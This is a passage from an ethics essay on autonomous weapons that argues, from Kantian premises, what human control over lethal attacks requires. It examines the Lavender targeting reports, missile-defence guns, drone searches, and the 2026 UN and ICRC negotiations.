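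The survey is a poor test of refusal, however. The team asked what the troops believed, what they had done and whether they would report a comrade, but the answers do not show how many had refused an order or stopped somebody else. Many more of them approved of torture than admitted hitting anyone. Discipline or conscience may have held them back, or they may not have admitted everything. The answers about reporting are the most worrying for a critic who relies on conscience. Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968 and then reported it, is famous partly because so few others tried to stop it.

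Heller generalises from evidence of this kind. He says critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he decides to do, and that this soldier "does not exist". Biases, exhaustion and fear distort real soldiers' decisions. Heller grants that compassion sometimes helps, but he thinks it can also lead to bad decisions, and that anger and stress do much more harm than compassion does good.

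This objection is convincing against anyone who says that human beings generally fight well. It has less force against Leveringhaus, whose argument requires only that people can refuse and sometimes do. It has hardly any force against a Kantian who thinks the judgement has to be a person's own, though he would have to defend that view knowing how badly people often judge.

### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept much of this unflattering picture of soldiers but think it leaves out the atrocities people commit calmly rather than in anger, as part of a system that sorts human beings into categories and processes them. Removing anger from war does nothing to prevent this kind of killing and might make it easier.

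The psychologist Herbert Kelman described how people lose their usual inhibitions against violence. When an authority approves the killing, those who carry it out no longer feel that they are deciding anything. As the work becomes routine, they have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. They also come to see the victims as less than human. Kelman thought the killers lose something too, because they stop acting on their own values.

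In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead, which encouraged troops to count almost any dead Vietnamese as an enemy. Wayne Smith, an army medic, said the system gave people an incentive to kill and ruined their values. Later, the American drone programme at first targeted confirmed senior terrorists, but drifted towards people of little importance. An intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Barack Obama recalled having to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

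Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three of Kelman's effects. Operators tend to trust a computer's recommendation much as they would a superior officer's. Each engineer, analyst and commander handles a small part of the work. The software represents the people it targets as patterns of data. Renic and Schwarz do not claim that using such weapons is morally close to genocide, and they accept that armies always need some organisation.

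The paper's examples show that an orderly system can make decent people take part in terrible things, which weakens the claim that a calm machine must be an improvement. But humans ran those systems and did most of the killing, so the examples do not show that machines would be worse. Better identification could also prevent some deaths that have little to do with cruelty. According to a study cited in the paper's own notes, human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan.

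Their argument about the people who remain is more persuasive. They quote the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in 1959 to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot tormented by his small part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that people could now serve "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine. An operator with a few seconds to stop an attack is in much the same position. She could refuse, as could the man threatened by the prince, but unlike him she does not know exactly what she is being asked to do.

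## What human control these arguments require

The arguments against delegation require a person to be involved enough in an attack for it to count as her decision. This is stricter than the military term "on the loop", which still applies to an operator who has only a few seconds to stop an attack. The term describes her place in the system, not what she decides. Kant set no test for this kind of control, so the five conditions below are reconstructed from his texts and from later arguments.

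| Condition on the person who decides | Main argument for it | An approval click fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| She has the relevant facts | Kant's inquisitor, who relied on documents he could not vouch for | she sees a name and a score but not the evidence |
| She has time to examine them | The diligence Kant expects of conscience | she has seconds for each target |
| She judges this attack, not only a class of attacks | The non-delegation argument | she confirms a list that somebody else accepted as a whole |
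| She can refuse | Kant's example of the prince, and Leveringhaus on holding fire | the attack goes ahead unless she objects in time |
| Others can hold her to be its author | Imputation, and the agent-relative duty not to murder | nobody can tell whose approval led to the attack |

A click can also meet all five requirements, because an officer may click only after spending an hour on the file and coming to believe that the attack is permissible.

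Someone who rejects the non-delegation argument can drop the requirement that a commander judge the particular attack, but still insist that the commander have the facts and the time to check, because sending any weapon without checking is negligent. The requirement to judge the attack should cover who is at this place on this occasion, without requiring the commander to examine every victim, so that it still permits ordinary artillery. Under this requirement, the machine may apply only descriptions that need little more than measurement.

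Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, gives another reason for the time condition. He rejects Asaro's claim that a machine wrongs the person it kills, partly because soldiers have never owed their enemies a reason. He thinks delegation wrongs the living, because people develop judgement by reflecting on their own and others' experience, and faster weapons will leave them less chance to form it or use it. Calling this a violation of dignity may be an exaggeration, but an officer who has only ever confirmed a machine's choices may not know what to do when the machine is wrong.

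### Shooting down missiles

A gun such as the Phalanx has to fire at an incoming missile before anyone could examine the missile. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, still accepts such guns. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he argues that any credible treaty would have to exempt them. He would require constant human supervision and have the crew keep the gun off until warned of an attack. The gun could defend only places or vehicles with people in them, and only against incoming weapons.

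The Kantian conditions allow a ship's automatic gun to shoot down missiles, with no exception needed. A missile has no right not to be shot down, so nobody has to judge whether destroying it is permissible. The captain does have to judge the risk of hitting something else, but she can do that beforehand by finding out what aircraft fly nearby. She can refuse to use the gun by leaving it off, and if she turns it on, she makes that decision herself.

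The case is harder when people are flying nearby. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The crew made the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and little chance to check the classification. Gubrud notes that people supervising such systems have often failed to call off a mistaken attack. Supervision is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the weapon off when friendly or civilian aircraft may be close.

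### The drone search

The commander who sends the loitering drone can meet most of the conditions before she activates it. She can study the area and the test results, she can decide against the search, and she is the author of her order. Once the drone is active, she lacks the facts about the man it attacks and cannot refuse to attack him, because the operator of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

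Governments have been debating a similar question at the United Nations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked them whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. The conditions suggest that they can, if the commander knows enough beforehand to settle the moral question. Suppose she has watched a ridge all morning and seen only howitzers firing at her troops. If she sends the drone to attack howitzers on that ridge for the next ten minutes, she knows fairly well what she has decided. If she orders it to attack combatants in a town for an hour, she leaves far more undecided.

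She could instead have the drone send her a picture and hold fire until she answered. She could then refuse any attack, and the drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon. But she would control the attack in the required sense only if the picture showed enough and she took the time to look.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on an Israeli system in which people did approve the targets. Six unnamed intelligence officers said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, the army approved wide use of its lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names and found the program right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".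 The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

At that pace, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list. That figure may be too low. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when training the program and included civil defence workers. Someone with a link to Hamas could therefore count as a correct result even if the army was not allowed to attack them.

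The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Later that month the Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture by an officer who led artificial intelligence work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that started from known Hamas members, ranked other people by how similar they were to those members, and had helped find new targets in 2021. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial, but it does not show how officers used Lavender in the war that began in 2023. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of that war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike.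 The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had kept to the law. No outside investigator is publicly known to have examined the files on individual strikes, so the claim about twenty seconds still rests on what the officers told reporters.

If their account is right, these approvals fail most of the conditions. The officer saw a name without knowing why it was on the list, and he had no time to find out. The army had already made the important judgement, about the list as a whole, when it accepted the sample. He could reject a name, but his check gave him almost no ground for doing so unless the target was a woman. He was still an author of the attack, because he knew what his approval was for and could have asked to see more. In Kahn's terms, both he and whoever set the pace had a negligent conscience.

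If the army's account is right, an analyst investigated each person separately and used the software as one source among several. That procedure could meet all five conditions. Both accounts include a human in the loop, so a person's approval of the attack doesn't by itself show that the conditions were met.

### What the rules require

The American directive of 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The drone's commander could satisfy that before take-off. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though supervised systems that defend ships and bases from incoming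 weapons are exempt. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions.

These rules help a commander know what her weapon is likely to do, but they do not require her to judge each attack, and they set no minimum time for doing so. How much control they require depends almost entirely on what counts as "appropriate". The update ordered in June 2026 was due by early September and may change the 2023 wording of American policy.

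The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closer to the Kantian conditions. In a working paper of August 2026, it recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a house that matters only because fighters are using it. This would rule out the drone search and allow the ship's gun. The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasted these with a bullet on a predictable path. But these bans would not cover software like Lavender if a person approves each target and a pilot drops the bomb.

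The United Nations talks have the same gap. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the group's definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A twenty-second approval may therefore be enough to take a system outside the definition. Sari adds that because the definition depends on what a combination of components can do, it might also cover software that recommends targets, if that software could feed an autonomous weapon. In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so an officer who had to approve an attack might struggle to find out where the identification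 came from. The ICRC was more satisfied with the definition in the July draft, which it called workable and principled.

The experts agreed that the law requires human control and judgement, but governments disagree about what that involves. The experts' December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". After the group adopted its report, Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

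Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report. The final version does not mention ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Without traceability, it is harder to establish who was the author of an attack. The chair said the report still requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects, which supports, in general terms, the condition about facts.

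The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Seven countries had proposed going straight to negotiations. But the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), so any one can block an agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

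As of December 2026, there is therefore still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. General humanitarian law applies to them, and its duty to take feasible precautions overlaps with the conditions about facts and time. It places its obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as noted in a Reuters interview with the chair published in ThePrint. Some governments think this leaves an accountability gap that new rules should close. A Kantian would agree that people must answer for attacks but would not want to close the gap by giving the obligations to machines.

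### Public conscience

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to conscience through the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under its modern version, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps interpret other rules. A government can also reply that existing law covers these weapons.

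Conscience in Kant's sense is an inner court that judges one person's own conduct, while public conscience consists of shared attitudes about what anyone may do, including governments and armies. Most people might condemn the drone search without having examined anything they did themselves. The commander might acquit herself after careful thought even though the public condemned her. An opinion poll can be evidence of the public's attitudes, but it cannot replace her own judgment of what she did.

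In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about robotic weapons that could "independently make targeting and firing decisions without humans in the loop". Of those surveyed, 39% were strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed. Carpenter did not ask why, so some opponents may have doubted the technology or objected to war in general.

In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos put a similar question to nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries, in an online survey for the campaign against these weapons. It explained that the systems would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the time. About 42% were strongly opposed and another 19% somewhat opposed. Ipsos then gave the opponents a list of reasons, and 66% of them, or about 41% of everyone in the survey, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not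 be allowed to kill". This suggests that many people have a moral objection, though it does not show how strongly they would hold to it if the machine killed fewer civilians.

Sparrow takes such hostility as a sign that killing people by robot expresses disrespect. But respect for conventional attitudes may be a fairly weak reason to act. Suppose an enemy nation believes that copper pollutes the soul and asks its opponents not to use copper bullets. If other bullets work as well, its opponents have some reason to agree, even if they think the belief is superstitious. They have much less reason if changing bullets would prolong the war. For a Kantian, following people's conventions is one way to respect them, but protecting their lives is usually a more important one. Some conventions also deserve no weight, such as an enemy's demand to face only soldiers of its own race. So public revulsion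 counts most against using the drone when soldiers would do equally well.

Gubrud wants to use this revulsion to drive a campaign, but he does not claim that it proves the weapons wrong. He doubts that the existing laws of war rule them out, because a commander may accept some risk that a machine will err, just as she accepts that her soldiers may. He therefore proposes a new principle, that "machines shall not decide to kill", which he says need not follow from existing law or philosophy. His reason is that war has so far consisted of deliberate acts by people who feel the burden of killing and can decide that enough people have died, whereas machines might continue a conflict after everyone had lost the will to fight it.

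This is a reason to preserve the power to refuse, and it does not depend on what most people think. But Gubrud recognises a problem with his own wording. A missile that called off its attack when it detected people near the target would in effect be deciding whether to kill, yet it seems better than a missile that could not. He treats this as a borderline case and says that people have to draw the line somewhere. The conditions on human control handle it more easily. If the missile can only cancel an attack that a person has already judged permissible, that person still makes the judgement, and the people near the target have one more chance to live.
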